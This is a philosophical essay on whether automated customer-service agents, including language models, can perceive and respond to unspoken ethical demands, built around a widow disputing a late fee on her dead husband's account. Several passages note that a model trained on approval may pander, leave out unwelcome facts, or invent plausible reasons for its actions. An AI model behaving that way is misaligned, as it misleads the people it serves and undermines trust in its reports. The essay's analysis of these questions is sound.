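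An agent has to understand what a customer means, which may go well beyond what she says. Suppose she writes, "I did ring about this." Literally, she is reporting a telephone call. She is also pointing out that the company has no excuse, and hoping she won't have to start again from the beginning. An agent that responds by asking for the date of the call has understood only the literal meaning.

The meaning of an act also depends on the social practices around it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe treating someone with dignity as a "thick social practice" that requires awareness of a great deal of context. They contrast it with the thin technical act of biometric verification, which checks a face or a fingerprint and confirms only that this is a unique individual. They worry about a society that lets such checks replace treating people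 with dignity.

Telephone security questions are a milder example. Before the widow can discuss the account, she may have to give the account holder's date of birth. Most callers do this without thinking, but she is giving her dead husband's birthday, and the automated agent replies, "Great, thanks!" The company may have good reason to check, since fraudsters could also ring about dead people's accounts. But to recognise that "great" is the wrong word, the agent would need to know something about birthdays and grief that no security procedure covers.

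Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat dignity as a status that communities confer on people, whereas Kant held that every person has it inherently. Their point about context doesn't depend on this view of dignity. Løgstrup might still have resisted giving social practice such a large role. Rabjerg and Stern (2019), in *On Knud E. Løgstrup’s “Humanism and Christianity”*, emphasise that he bases ethics neither on what people say they want nor on social norms. The two views could be reconciled if norms determine what an act means but the demand comes from the person the act affects. For example, the norm is to say "I'm sorry for your loss" to a bereaved customer, but a woman who has already heard it from nine companies that week may be grateful if the tenth just deals with her bill.

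Knowing what most bereaved people would feel still doesn't settle what this woman needs. Suppose she asks the company to close her husband's number today and hasn't thought about his voicemail greeting, which will be deleted and may be one of the few recordings she has of his voice. Løgstrup describes two mistakes that apply here, pandering and encroachment. He is scathing about what people call being nice, which he thinks consists largely of going along with others and avoiding anything unwelcome. An agent that closes the number at once, with a warm message, panders to her in this way. An agent that refuses to close it, because the company has decided that widows regret these things, encroaches on her life. Løgstrup thought people encroached on others with the clearest conscience when their view of life had become a rigid system. He offers no principle for avoiding both mistakes, so people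 have to judge each case as best they can, and he expects them usually to get it wrong.

In this case the agent can simply ask her, "Closing the number will delete his voicemail greeting. Would you like to save it first?" The question takes only a moment to answer and leaves the decision with her, as Darwall would want. To ask it, an agent must recognise that it doesn't know what she wants and that the answer matters. But she was also hoping to avoid questions, so the agent has to separate those that only she can answer from those the record already answers, such as when her husband died.

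### Moral perception and the limits of rules

A good representative uses these abilities together. When she opens the account and reads the line about the death, it doesn't occur to her to ask about the upgrade. Several philosophers have thought this is closer to seeing than to reasoning from principles, and that people can get better at it.

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that much of moral life happens in how people look at one another, before they choose how to act. Her word for looking at someone well was "attention", which she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil. Panizza's *Attention in Iris Murdoch (1919–1999)* quotes her description of it as a "just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". In Murdoch's best-known example, a mother-in-law finds her son's wife good-hearted but unpolished and too familiar. She suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy,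 looks again, and gradually comes to see the young woman as fresh and spontaneous. Murdoch thinks the mother-in-law has done real moral work, even though she behaved beautifully throughout and her outward conduct did not change.

Self-concern usually gets in the way of attention, and Murdoch calls the resulting distortions fantasy. A representative worried about his average call time may see a slow, repetitive caller mainly as a threat to it. If he learns to notice that worry and set it aside, he will find out more about her, which is a reason to call attention a skill.

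Løgstrup also praises unreflective responses in his later writings. Darwall's review recounts Løgstrup's example from a Joseph Conrad novel, in which a ship lists in a hurricane and the crew realise that a sailor they despise is trapped below. They rescue him at great risk without stopping to think, but go back to hating him once they have time to reflect. Løgstrup takes this to show that moral reflection can spoil a good response. It might equally show that immediate responses are unreliable, since the crew had presumably not reasoned their way into despising him. Moral perception needs training and correction, because first impressions may be wrong.

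The philosopher John McDowell used the idea of moral perception to argue that no set of rules could capture what virtue requires. A kind person reliably knows what kindness calls for, and McDowell treats this knowledge as a sensitivity to situations. However carefully someone wrote the rules, they would encounter cases where applying them mechanically seemed plainly wrong.

The widow's company might adopt a rule that no one should ask a bereaved caller for facts already on file. Then a man calls whose file records the wrong person as dead, and someone does need to ask him. The company adds an exception for doubtful records. The next caller has been alone in the house for two weeks and wants someone to ask about his wife, so the agent's brisk avoidance of the subject seems cold to him. The company can add another exception, but it knows to do so only because someone could already see that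 the rule had failed.

McDowell supports the argument with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add two, reaches 1,000, and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is going on as before. A second rule for applying the first won't necessarily help, because he could misapply that as well. Other people agree on 1,002 because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. McDowell thinks moral concepts also depend on a shared sense of this kind.

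He also thinks that moral requirements "silence" competing considerations, an idea that Bakhurst (2022) sets out and defends in *Categorical Moral Requirements*. For someone who sees a situation rightly, the competing considerations no longer count as reasons at all, so there is nothing to weigh the moral reasons against. A representative who weighed sparing the widow's feelings against the commission on a new handset would already have missed something about her.

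One reply to McDowell comes from the tradition of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, in which moral rules state what counts for or against an act but do not settle what to do. The rule "That a caller is bereaved counts against asking about the death" still holds for the lonely widower, although other considerations outweigh it in his case. A company could write down many such rules. They would help its staff know what to look for, but someone would still have to judge how much each consideration matters in a particular case.

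So the argument shows at most that a code of rules will always be incomplete. Much of what the widow needed was foreseeable, and a rule in the billing software could have provided it, but noticing matters for the demands that no one foresaw.

### Which automated agents the argument touches

Telephone menus and scripted chatbots are more or less rulebooks. McDowell's argument explains why adding more rules won't stop them failing customers whose situations nobody anticipated. The company could write a script about late fees charged after a death, which would help this widow, but it wouldn't help the next one if she called about a voicemail greeting.

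A language model learns how to respond through training, which adjusts a vast set of numbers, in the later stages to favour responses that people rate highly. The model does not look anything up in a moral code when it replies, and no one has to write a rule about late fees after a death. Companies do give their models written instructions, and some developers also train models on written principles. But an instruction such as "be considerate to bereaved customers" has an effect only because the model has already learned from a great many examples how considerate people write. A new representative given the same instruction would rely on his upbringing in much the same way.

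McDowell's argument gives no reason to think that a machine cannot notice ethical demands. He was arguing against the idea of a moral code that a person with no feeling for kindness could read and apply correctly. A model is a computer program and so follows rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and nobody could use its numbers as a code of that kind. Human brains presumably obey the laws of physics, and this doesn't make kindness any easier to write out as rules. If anything, McDowell's argument suggests that a machine would have to learn to notice ethical demands from cases, which is roughly how developers train language models.

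### Patterns in text and the person writing in

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that a language model notices anything about the widow herself. It has learned what people tend to write after sentences like hers, and that might only be knowledge about sentences.

Text can teach a model something about silent demands, contrary to one version of this objection. People in need may say nothing at the time, but they and others write about such moments afterwards, in complaints, novels and advice columns. A model can learn from these that bereaved people dislike repeating themselves. No text contains what this particular widow has left unsaid, but a human representative reading the same chat window doesn't know it either.

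The objection is stronger when it concerns her as an individual. A model learns from thousands of bereaved customers what generally suits them. If her husband was violent and she is mostly relieved, a long paragraph of sympathy would be painful to read, but the model may write one because that is what usually comes next in such conversations. People generalise like this too, but a tactful person picks up hints. A model's reply also depends on her words, so it could change if she mentioned how peaceful the house is now.

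An experiment could test whether it would, and Martin's yacht suggests a design in which the situation changes but the wording stays the same. Suppose two women each type "please cancel my husband's phone". One account has a note that he has died, and the other has a note that a thief took the handset. An agent that offers condolences to both women, or to neither, is responding only to the wording.

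A model's manner is poor evidence of whether it notices unstated demands. Leibo and colleagues point out that designers decide whether an AI system insults its users or treats them respectfully, and implement that decision through training on human feedback. A model trained to be considerate may treat everyone that way, including people it has completely misunderstood.

Murdoch's idea of attention sets a higher standard than any of this. Panizza explains that seeing someone justly requires an engaged attitude, both rational and emotional, and a desire to see the person as she is, not just detached accuracy. If a language model has no desires, it doesn't attend to anyone in this sense, however reliably it finds the line about the death. It also has no shift to finish and no vanity to protect, so it lacks the usual sources of fantasy. But training it on people's approval could encourage the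 pandering that Løgstrup disliked.

Murdoch's mother-in-law behaved impeccably before she saw her daughter-in-law justly, so a model's good behaviour would not prove that it was attending to the widow. But the widow's unspoken wish was fairly modest. An agent that found the note, didn't ask about the death and offered to save the greeting would have recognised what her situation called for, even if it did so without love. Løgstrup, however, thinks the demand always falls on a particular person, who holds part of another's life and is responsible for it. A machine could be very good at working out what a demand requires without being someone it could fall on.

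## Whether responding to a demand takes consciousness, feeling or responsibility

Philosophers call anyone who can be subject to moral demands a moral agent. Most adults are moral agents, while toddlers and cash machines aren't. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent roughly as an entity that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Various writers also require that it be conscious, have moral feelings or govern itself, and they usually say that machines don't qualify. But the widow could get much of what she wants from something that isn't a moral agent, so we need to check which of these requirements, if any, each thing she wants depends on.

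In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) locates her own view using the computer ethicist James Moor's four classes of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent has effects that matter morally, like the billing software that charged the widow. An implicit ethical agent has ethics built into its design, like software that blocks late fees after a death. An explicit ethical agent can identify an ethical problem and work out a solution for itself. A full ethical agent can also do this, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something).

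Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that explicit and full ethical agents are the same class, because only something that can feel could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. If she is right, a language model that seems to grasp the widow's situation is the same kind of thing as a billing rule, only much more elaborate.

### Zombies on the helpdesk

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz describes a moral zombie that gives to charity, defends the weak and occasionally betrays a friend, all without sympathy or guilt. She accepts that people can imagine such a creature, but thinks it is contradictory to call it a moral agent. She considers algorithms partial moral zombies because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail but feel nothing.

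Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must act on something that matters to it.
2. Nothing matters to an entity that cannot feel pleasure or pain.
3. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, but she says the same of rocks and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms do feel. Her opponents mostly attack her claim that nothing matters without feeling. She takes this claim from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. She says that for a machine without feelings, a value could only be an item on a list with a numerical weight. She doesn't require much experience, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour if they know what pain is like.

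Véliz adapts Darwall's example of the man standing on your foot. A woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and it does. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. But the woman could also have said that the zombie had no right to stand there, and it isn't obvious that anyone needs to have felt pain to understand that. Likewise, the company should cancel the widow's late fee because she never owed it, but it should avoid asking about the death because the question would hurt her. Véliz's argument is therefore stronger for the widow's unspoken wish not to be asked about the death than for the fee.

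Semler imagines a robot with every ability except phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. Information could still reach the robot's memory and reasoning, but it would feel no pain. Semler argues that this robot could have the four main abilities that moral agency needs.

The robot could act intentionally, because that requires only beliefs, desires and intentions, which often don't feel like anything. People can believe that Switzerland is a country without noticing that they do. The robot could also have moral concepts. When people think about someone else's pain, they use a concept of pain seen from outside, and the robot could know that those in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad.

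The robot could also respond to moral reasons. Semler divides this into picking out the morally relevant facts, treating them as counting for or against an act, and changing its behaviour accordingly. In the widow's case, the robot would pick out the note about the death, treat it as a reason not to ask about her husband, and ask after all if the note turned out to belong to another account. Finally, the robot could understand morality. Semler borrows tests of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as explaining in your own words why an act is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case.

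Véliz would reply that all of this needs at least a little experience to start from. Semler doubts that people learn much about others by extrapolating from themselves. A depressed person may reasonably object when a friend claims to understand depression because she has been sad. People also know that hurting an octopus is wrong, even though they have no idea what it is like to be one. Likewise, a young representative whose only bereavement was the death of a hamster will probably respond better to the widow if he has listened to bereaved people than if he thinks hard about his own loss.

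Still, he has been sad, and so has everyone in Semler's examples. Semler concedes that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that something could is partly speculation. He settles for shifting the burden of proof to people who think consciousness is necessary.

Semler is more convincing than Véliz on whether machines can detect demands. Véliz expects them to fail mainly because they follow proxies for what matters. A robot programmed never to make people cry, for example, would refuse to vaccinate children. This objection is close to McDowell's point about rules, and it has less force against a language model, which learns from cases. Véliz is also predicting how well machines will perform, and people can test that prediction without settling what machines feel.

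Véliz also says that an algorithm can't be persuaded with good reasons, only programmed. That claim, made in 2021, is harder to defend now that a customer can tell a language model that her husband died before the bill was due, and the model may change its answer. Véliz could say that the sentence worked as an input and not as a reason, but she would then need to explain the difference without pointing to anything the model does.

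*Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at Leeds (Gudmunsen, 2023), gives another argument against requiring consciousness. People are good at telling who is a moral agent, even though they can't check whether anyone else is conscious. One objection is that people do know that other humans are conscious. Another is that a condition can be real and still be very hard to verify. For example, people called men fathers for thousands of years before paternity tests existed. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness really is in doubt. This answers the first objection, but it doesn't seem to answer the second.

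### Knowing that it hurts and not minding

An entity might be able to feel pain and still not care about anyone else's. Psychopaths are the standard example. According to Véliz, they can report what other people think is right and wrong, and some are highly intelligent, but they feel no guilt and have no moral convictions of their own. She agrees with philosophers who deny that psychopaths are full moral agents. She considers the ability to feel pleasure and pain necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, since psychopaths are conscious. She suggests that moral emotions such as compassion and regret may also be necessary.

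The philosopher Elisa Aaltola, whose argument Semler discusses, separates cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. She says psychopaths are good at the first and bad at the second, while autistic people are the reverse, and concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett had used autism to argue the opposite. She held that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate morally, so moral agency cannot require empathy. The two evidently also disagree about whether autistic people have empathy.

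Semler thinks the evidence from psychopaths fits other explanations equally well. Psychopaths may understand morality and behave badly anyway, which would make them bad moral agents. Or they may fail because they are generally poor at governing themselves, since they show a range of such problems. Because they differ from other people in several ways, their conduct can't show what the lack of sympathy does by itself. No one has met a being with excellent cognitive empathy, no affective empathy and no other deficits.

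A machine might come closer to that description than any psychopath does. A psychopathic representative could read the note, spare the widow every painful question and cancel her fee because his bonus depends on customer ratings. But he also knows where she is vulnerable, and might exploit that if it earned him more. Software has no bonus to earn, though the company that runs it has to consider revenue.

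Véliz gives the example of some American for-profit colleges that sell expensive degrees. On the evidence she cites, these degrees help graduates in the job market no more than not going to college at all. The colleges used algorithms to find potential applicants in the poorest postal codes who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans, or whose searches suggested post-traumatic stress. The software was apparently good at detecting vulnerability, and the colleges used what it found to sell courses. A telephone company could similarly use a note about a death to offer the widow a cheaper contract for one.

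So besides detecting a demand accurately, a machine needs something that leads it to treat the person well. In people, sympathy often does this. Véliz quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who says that without feeling "all options are on an equal footing". An automated agent's options are not on an equal footing, because training has made some replies far more likely than others, but it is doubtful that this amounts to caring. Sympathy doesn't always work well, though, and other things can take its place. Semler points out that fear, frustration and self-interest pull people away from what they ought to do, and that people sometimes help others simply because it is right.

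### The right act for the wrong reason

Suppose a language model cancels the widow's fee and never mentions the death. She would see the same messages whether it did so because the record showed that she owed nothing or because its training favoured behaviour that earns high ratings from bereaved customers.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think such differences can matter, at least where lives are at stake. Their paper *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* is about weapons that select their own targets. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, they found most existing objections to these weapons too contingent, because the objections rest on shortcomings that a better machine wouldn't have. They wanted an objection that would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person.

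Purves and his co-authors imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, though he kills only those whom the laws of war allow him to kill. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the same laws and is indifferent to the people he kills. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that sent either of them, even if a decent soldier would have fired the same shots. Purves and his co-authors compare an autonomous weapon to the sociopath because they think it can't take anything as a reason. On one account, taking something as a reason requires a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of an act. On another, the consideration must strike the agent as important when it thinks about the act. They deny that machines can meet either condition.

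They think this objection is strong but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also hope it does not count against peaceful machines such as driverless cars. Their argument therefore probably does not condemn a chatbot for cancelling a late fee from the wrong motive.

Purves and his co-authors argue, like McDowell, that nobody can write morality down as a code. Semler replies that this would be a problem with how people program machines, not with a lack of consciousness. Purves and his co-authors also suggest that moral judgement may need felt experience, and two of them later argued, with Brian Talbot, that robots can't act for reasons because they aren't conscious. Semler objects that they don't explain why a lack of consciousness would rule out moral agency.

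Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, requires much less of an agent. The paper defines an action as behaviour that people can reasonably explain both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only causes, because nobody can seriously suppose that the mosquito thought it over. A hiccup also has only causes, but holding your breath to stop the hiccups is an action.

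Hooker's example of a machine that acts is a household robot that has not done the dishes. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic has advised it to stay away from water. Hooker says it is rational to regard the robot as an agent if the owner can routinely have exchanges like this with it, even if the robot has no feelings and the owner knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

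Hooker goes further and argues that anything that really acts for reasons will act ethically. Reasons have to hold for everyone in the same position, so an agent can't coherently act on one that would stop working if everybody acted on it. Suppose an automated agent tells the widow that someone will ring her back, just to end the conversation. If every company's agent did this, customers would stop believing the promise, and it would no longer end conversations. Hooker concludes that the agent has no coherent reason for the lie, so telling it is mere behaviour, not action. But this would mean that a liar who plans carefully hasn't acted at all, which is hard to believe.

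His test for agency has a more practical problem. A language model has learned from text how people explain themselves, so it can write a plausible reason for almost anything it does, whether or not that reason influenced what it did. People also invent reasons afterwards. Semler's requirement that an agent would act differently if the reasons were different is a better check. If the model's stated reason for cancelling the fee is that the death came first, it should keep the fee when the dates are reversed.

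Semler doesn't claim that existing systems meet these standards. Semler allows that some of them use moral concepts accurately, but requires more before crediting them with having those concepts. They must, for example, be able to tell moral rules, such as not chasing money that nobody owes, from conventional ones, such as asking callers for a reference number. Semler rules out "simple chatbots" and expects that building an artificial moral agent will take a long time. A language model that can read an account and reverse a charge is hardly a simple chatbot, so its status remains open.

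The reasons that justify an act can also differ from the reasons that move someone to do it. Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* gives the example of a father who jumps in to save his drowning daughter without deliberating. The rescue is still justified because he is her father and can swim. Similarly, what the widow told the company three weeks ago justifies cancelling the fee, whatever happens inside the software. But the software's own reasons affect how far she can rely on it. A model that is really pursuing high ratings will help her as long as helping pleases her, but it may not mention that closing the account deletes her husband's voicemail greeting.

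### Whose judgement it is

Véliz goes through eight meanings of "autonomy" that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished. One of them, managing without help, also applies to tornadoes. Only self-governance and reasons-responsiveness seem to her to matter for moral agency, and she thinks algorithms have neither because they can't question the goals people give them. A killer robot, for example, can't reflect on its work and become a pacifist. She says a chess program that had moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off in protest.

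Gudmunsen is more optimistic about machines in principle, and argues that one could respond to moral reasons without being conscious. But a moral agent must also be autonomous, and artificial agents normally fail to be both at once. Gudmunsen blames this partly on moral deference, relying on someone else's judgement of what is right. When a new representative asks his supervisor whether to cancel the fee and does as she says, the widow gets the right result, but the judgement was the supervisor's. On Gudmunsen's view, a machine that gets its moral answers from people in this way isn't responsible for them.

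The other difficulty is that artificial agents are designed. Gudmunsen argues that designed agents are generally not autonomous, though some special kinds of design might avoid this. Together, the two difficulties mean that the more carefully a developer makes sure a model treats bereaved people well, the less its good conduct seems to be its own. Gudmunsen suggests letting artificial agents evolve their responses to moral reasons, as human beings did.

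Hooker would say that this asks too much. He thinks developers can choose a machine's goals and personality without making it less autonomous, because it still acts on coherent reasons, and nature and society shape people in much the same way. That is a fair reply to the general worry about design. But a telephone company can change its model's instructions at any time, and although it can threaten a representative's job, it can't change his conscience that way.

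The widow would notice the difference if the company's policy were bad. Suppose the company lets only the account holder close an account, and the account holder was her husband. A representative might see how absurd this is and close the account anyway, or refuse to send her another letter. A model that always follows the policy will keep asking to speak to her husband. But changing the rule would help her just as much, and she wouldn't have to hope for a brave representative.

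It also isn't clear that she should want an automated agent with values of its own. Véliz cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An agent that had evolved its own values might govern itself well and still be indifferent to how widows are treated. She may need an agent that defers to people with good judgement, if the aim is to detect her demand and act on it. Autonomy matters more to whether the agent's kindness is its own, which is part of what people usually mean when they say someone respected them.

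### Who can answer for the late fee

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in his essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that ordinary human relationships are built on what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. He thought people hold one another responsible mainly through these attitudes, which respond to whether another person has shown good will, ill will or indifference. People expect some good will even from strangers. In an example of Ho's, Jane falls on some stairs, and Charlie, a stranger, sees that she is hurt and walks on. Jane reasonably resents this, even though she could have got up by herself in a minute.

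Ho applies this to robots that have no feelings and are not persons. In the film *I, Robot*, a car accident traps a detective and a girl under water. A passing robot calculates that he has a 45% chance of survival and she has 11%, and it saves him while he shouts at it to save her. He resents robots from then on. Ho thinks this resentment makes his frustration worse, because he knows that the robot has no will for him to resent. A human rescuer could have apologised and said she meant no disrespect, and he might have forgiven her.

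On this view, the widow's anger should be directed at the people who deployed the chatbot, as Ho argues, and not at the chatbot itself. Véliz agrees that someone wronged by an algorithm should seek redress from those who designed, deployed and supervised it. She calls punishing a robot "mere staging", because being locked in a cell takes nothing from a robot that values nothing. She also warns that if people start blaming algorithms, the people responsible for them will escape blame and grow careless.

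Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders try to separate accountability from responsibility. They say an agent is accountable for a good or bad result if it was the source of it, and responsible only if it also had the right intentions. That would make the billing software accountable for the late fee. Véliz replies that morality is about judging agents, and that there is no point in identifying a moral agent if nobody can praise or blame it. Véliz is surely right in the widow's case. Knowing that the software was the source of the charge may help an engineer, but it is no use to the widow.

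Hooker would drop the idea of responsibility. Every agent's behaviour has causes it didn't choose, he says, and the need to hold someone responsible is really a need to encourage better conduct. He therefore suggests the law might sometimes make designers pay for what their machines do, even when they took every precaution, as American law already does with manufacturers of defective products. This could make telephone companies more careful with dead customers' accounts, and the widow might get some money. But the company would owe her that money even if it had done nothing wrong, so paying it would not be an admission that it wronged her.

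Some writers think that machines could take part in blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, useful ones should be able to interpret people's blame and respond to it properly. When the widow types "I told you this three weeks ago", an automated agent could plausibly treat this as a criticism, look for the error and stop repeating it. This would be useful, but the agent would be using her blame as a correction, much as it might use a corrected postcode.

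Semler asks why a zombie that had hurt someone couldn't be responsible for it, if it could explain why the act was wrong and offer the victim compensation. This won't convince anyone who, like Strawson, makes emotions central to responsibility, as Semler acknowledges. But the example shows that answering for a wrong has several parts: explaining what happened, admitting that it was wrong, putting it right and perhaps bearing some loss. An automated agent can give the explanation and, if the company authorises it, the admission and the refund, but it can't bear the loss. A human representative wouldn't pay the refund himself either, though he could feel ashamed of his employer.

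The widow's complaint is against the company, and companies are odd things to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that traditional accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences, and that technology complicates this. None of the people involved here decided to charge a dead man. One employee wrote the note about the death, another built billing software that ignores notes, and a manager may have decided that fixing it could wait.

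Semler mentions philosophers who hold that companies are moral agents in their own right, even though a company has no consciousness beyond that of its members. If they are right, the widow can hold the company responsible without finding the guilty employee, and whoever or whatever speaks for it need not be conscious. But a company has conscious members, and a defender of the consciousness requirement could say that the company can answer to the widow only because of them. In that case, a company can let a machine deliver its admission as long as someone there knows about the complaint and could be ashamed of it. A company would fail this condition if its chatbot settled every complaint without the staff hearing about it, however good the chatbot was.

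### Which requirement bears on which task

A requirement for one task may not apply to another. Even if a machine must be conscious to respect the widow, for example, one that isn't conscious may still be able to find the note about her husband's death and cancel the fee.

| Requirement | Who holds it | Who denies it, or thinks a machine could meet it | Task it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Véliz | Semler, Gudmunsen and Hooker deny it | Mainly expressing respect; also detecting, if Véliz is right that machines will fail in unfamiliar cases |
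| Moral feeling | Aaltola; Véliz thinks it may be necessary | Semler and Hooker deny it | Expressing respect; also acting, if nothing else leads the agent to use what it detects for the person's good |
| Acting for the right reasons | Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, about weapons | Hooker and Semler think a machine could meet it | Expressing respect; also acting, since an agent with the wrong reasons may stop helping when they no longer favour it |
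| Autonomy | Gudmunsen and Véliz | Hooker thinks a designed machine could meet it | Expressing respect; also acting, when company policy is wrong |
| Responsibility | Véliz; Ho, following Strawson, for resentment and apology | Hooker would drop the idea; Floridi and Sanders require only accountability | Expressing respect, above all in answering for a wrong |

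## Respectful treatment by a system that may hold no attitudes

People often call things considerate or insulting without supposing that the things have attitudes. A ramp beside the steps can be considerate, and a form that leaves no room for a foreign surname can be insulting. Similarly, someone can call an automated agent respectful without implying that it feels regret or concern. They may mean that it behaves as respect requires, or that the people who built and run it respect those who have to use it.

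### Judging the conduct

AI developers commonly want their systems to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, argue that these standards overlook how the same words can be kind in one situation and tactless in another. They distinguish overt offence, such as slurs and name-calling, from covert offence, where a remark looks neutral or friendly but insults someone in context. One of their examples is the message "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" A system can also offend covertly by changing the subject, giving unneeded help or repeating a mistake, especially one a customer has already corrected.

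Alberts and colleagues (all three with posts at Google Research) hold that how people feel treated has moral weight of its own, whether or not the machine could intend any offence. They mention people who felt that a self-checkout machine had shamed them in public. These people knew that the machine and its designer may not have meant to, but they still described the machine as rude.

It then sets out three duties, drawing on philosophy, healthcare and a psychological theory that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others:

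- **Autonomy.** The agent should not manipulate people or act on their behalf without permission, and should let them ask questions and negotiate how it helps them.
- **Competence.** It should treat people as capable equals. This means explaining what their choices involve, in clear and polite language, and waiting for them to ask before it gives extra help.
- **Self-worth.** It should treat what people say and feel as worth taking seriously. It should remember painful subjects, and say "sorry" only if its later behaviour can bear this out, for instance because it learns from the mistake.

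Alberts and colleagues offer these more as prompts for designers than as fixed rules. That flexibility is useful because the prompts can conflict. The widow didn't ask to be warned about the voicemail greeting, but she needs to know about it before she closes the number.

In *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022), Seymour, Binns and colleagues collect several older ideas of respect and ask what each would mean for a machine. Kant's requirement to treat people as ends, and never merely as means, counts against any system that exists mainly to harvest personal data, however courteous it is. It also counts against overriding a customer's choice because the system predicts she will regret it.

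The sociologist Erving Goffman saw social life as a kind of theatre. In his account, people show deference through rituals and conventions, signal through their demeanour how they expect to be treated, and help one another avoid embarrassment. If much everyday respect is a performance of this sort, a machine can take part in it. A chatbot could tell a customer that a payment "didn't go through" and offer another way to pay, without mentioning that her account is empty.

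Seymour and colleagues also describe the view that respect means leaving people room to act skilfully for themselves. Offering an older passenger your seat is considerate, but she may find it disrespectful if it implies that she can't stand. A chatbot that takes a bereaved customer through every step of a simple form could be disrespectful in the same way.

### What care robots can answer to

Laitinen and colleagues explain how moral standards can apply to a machine that has no duties. A clock has no duty to tell the time, but it ought to be reliable, and the clockmaker has a duty to make it so. Likewise, a care robot that isn't a moral agent ought to be one that supports people's dignity and doesn't violate it. They ask how far robots could do this for old people as vulnerable beings with needs, as agents who run their own lives, and as subjects with thoughts and feelings.

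A robot can meet some needs, for example by bringing medicine or helping someone wash. Laitinen and colleagues call this taking care of a person, and distinguish it from caring about her, which requires empathy. They conclude that care by robots alone would neglect people's need for human contact, though this matters less for someone who has plenty of contact elsewhere.

The prospects for supporting people's agency look better. One care-home resident could no longer move around by herself but kept her closets in order by telling a visiting friend how to arrange them. She made the decisions, and a robot could in principle do the kind of work her friend did.

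As for people's inner lives, a robot might remember that one resident drinks only from a glass, when hurried staff treat everybody the same. Laitinen and colleagues doubt that robots can also give her the emotional recognition that a friend or daughter does. The widow probably isn't looking for that from her telephone company. She needs the company to use what it knows about her, carry out her decisions and spare her some pain, and nothing in Laitinen and colleagues' account rules out a machine doing this.

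Laitinen and colleagues warn against comparing robots with ideal care. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey imagined an old woman whose only company is a robot seal, and whose meals are delivered by a robot that chats about the weather. Laitinen and colleagues reply that at present she may have no seal, and her meals may come from a busy nurse who leaves the tray and hurries off.

### Two replies to the widow

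Suppose the widow writes, "You've charged my husband a late fee. He died, and I did ring you about it." The automated agent has the account history and can change the account. The tables show whether each line of a poor reply and a better one meets the three duties set out by Alberts and colleagues.

| Poor reply | Autonomy | Competence | Self-worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi there! So sorry for your loss. I know just how you feel!" | Not at issue | Fails: too familiar | Fails: makes light of her grief by claiming to share it |
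| "For our records, please confirm the date he died." | Not at issue | Not at issue | Fails: ignores what she has already told the company |
| "Late fees can be confusing! We add one when a bill is overdue." | Not at issue | Fails: explains something she understands | Fails: brushes off her complaint |
| "As a goodwill gesture, I've removed the fee and closed the account." | Fails: closes the account without permission | Fails: doesn't mention the voicemail greeting | Doubtful: treats a debt to her as a favour |
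| "Sorry for any inconvenience. It won't happen again!" | Not at issue | Not at issue | Fails, unless the company has changed something |

| Better reply | Autonomy | Competence | Self-worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You told us three weeks ago that your husband had died. We should not have charged this fee or threatened debt collection." | Not at issue | Meets: plain and polite | Meets: takes her earlier call seriously |
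| "We have cancelled the fee and stopped the collection." | Meets: reverses the company's own act, so needs no permission | Meets: tells her where she stands | Meets: doesn't make her plead |
| "His number is still open. Closing it would delete his voicemail greeting, so we'll leave it until you decide." | Meets: leaves the choice to her | Meets: explains what the choice involves | Meets: allows that the recording may matter to her |
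| "This is an automated reply. A member of staff can take over if you prefer, and will have these notes." | Meets: lets her choose who helps | Meets: tells her what she is dealing with | Meets: spares her from starting again |

The poor reply contains no overt offence, so a filter for offensive language would pass it. It also cancels the fee. The better reply expresses less sympathy and does not use the word "sorry". The company could add an apology if it had stopped its billing software from charging dead customers, because that change would show its regret.

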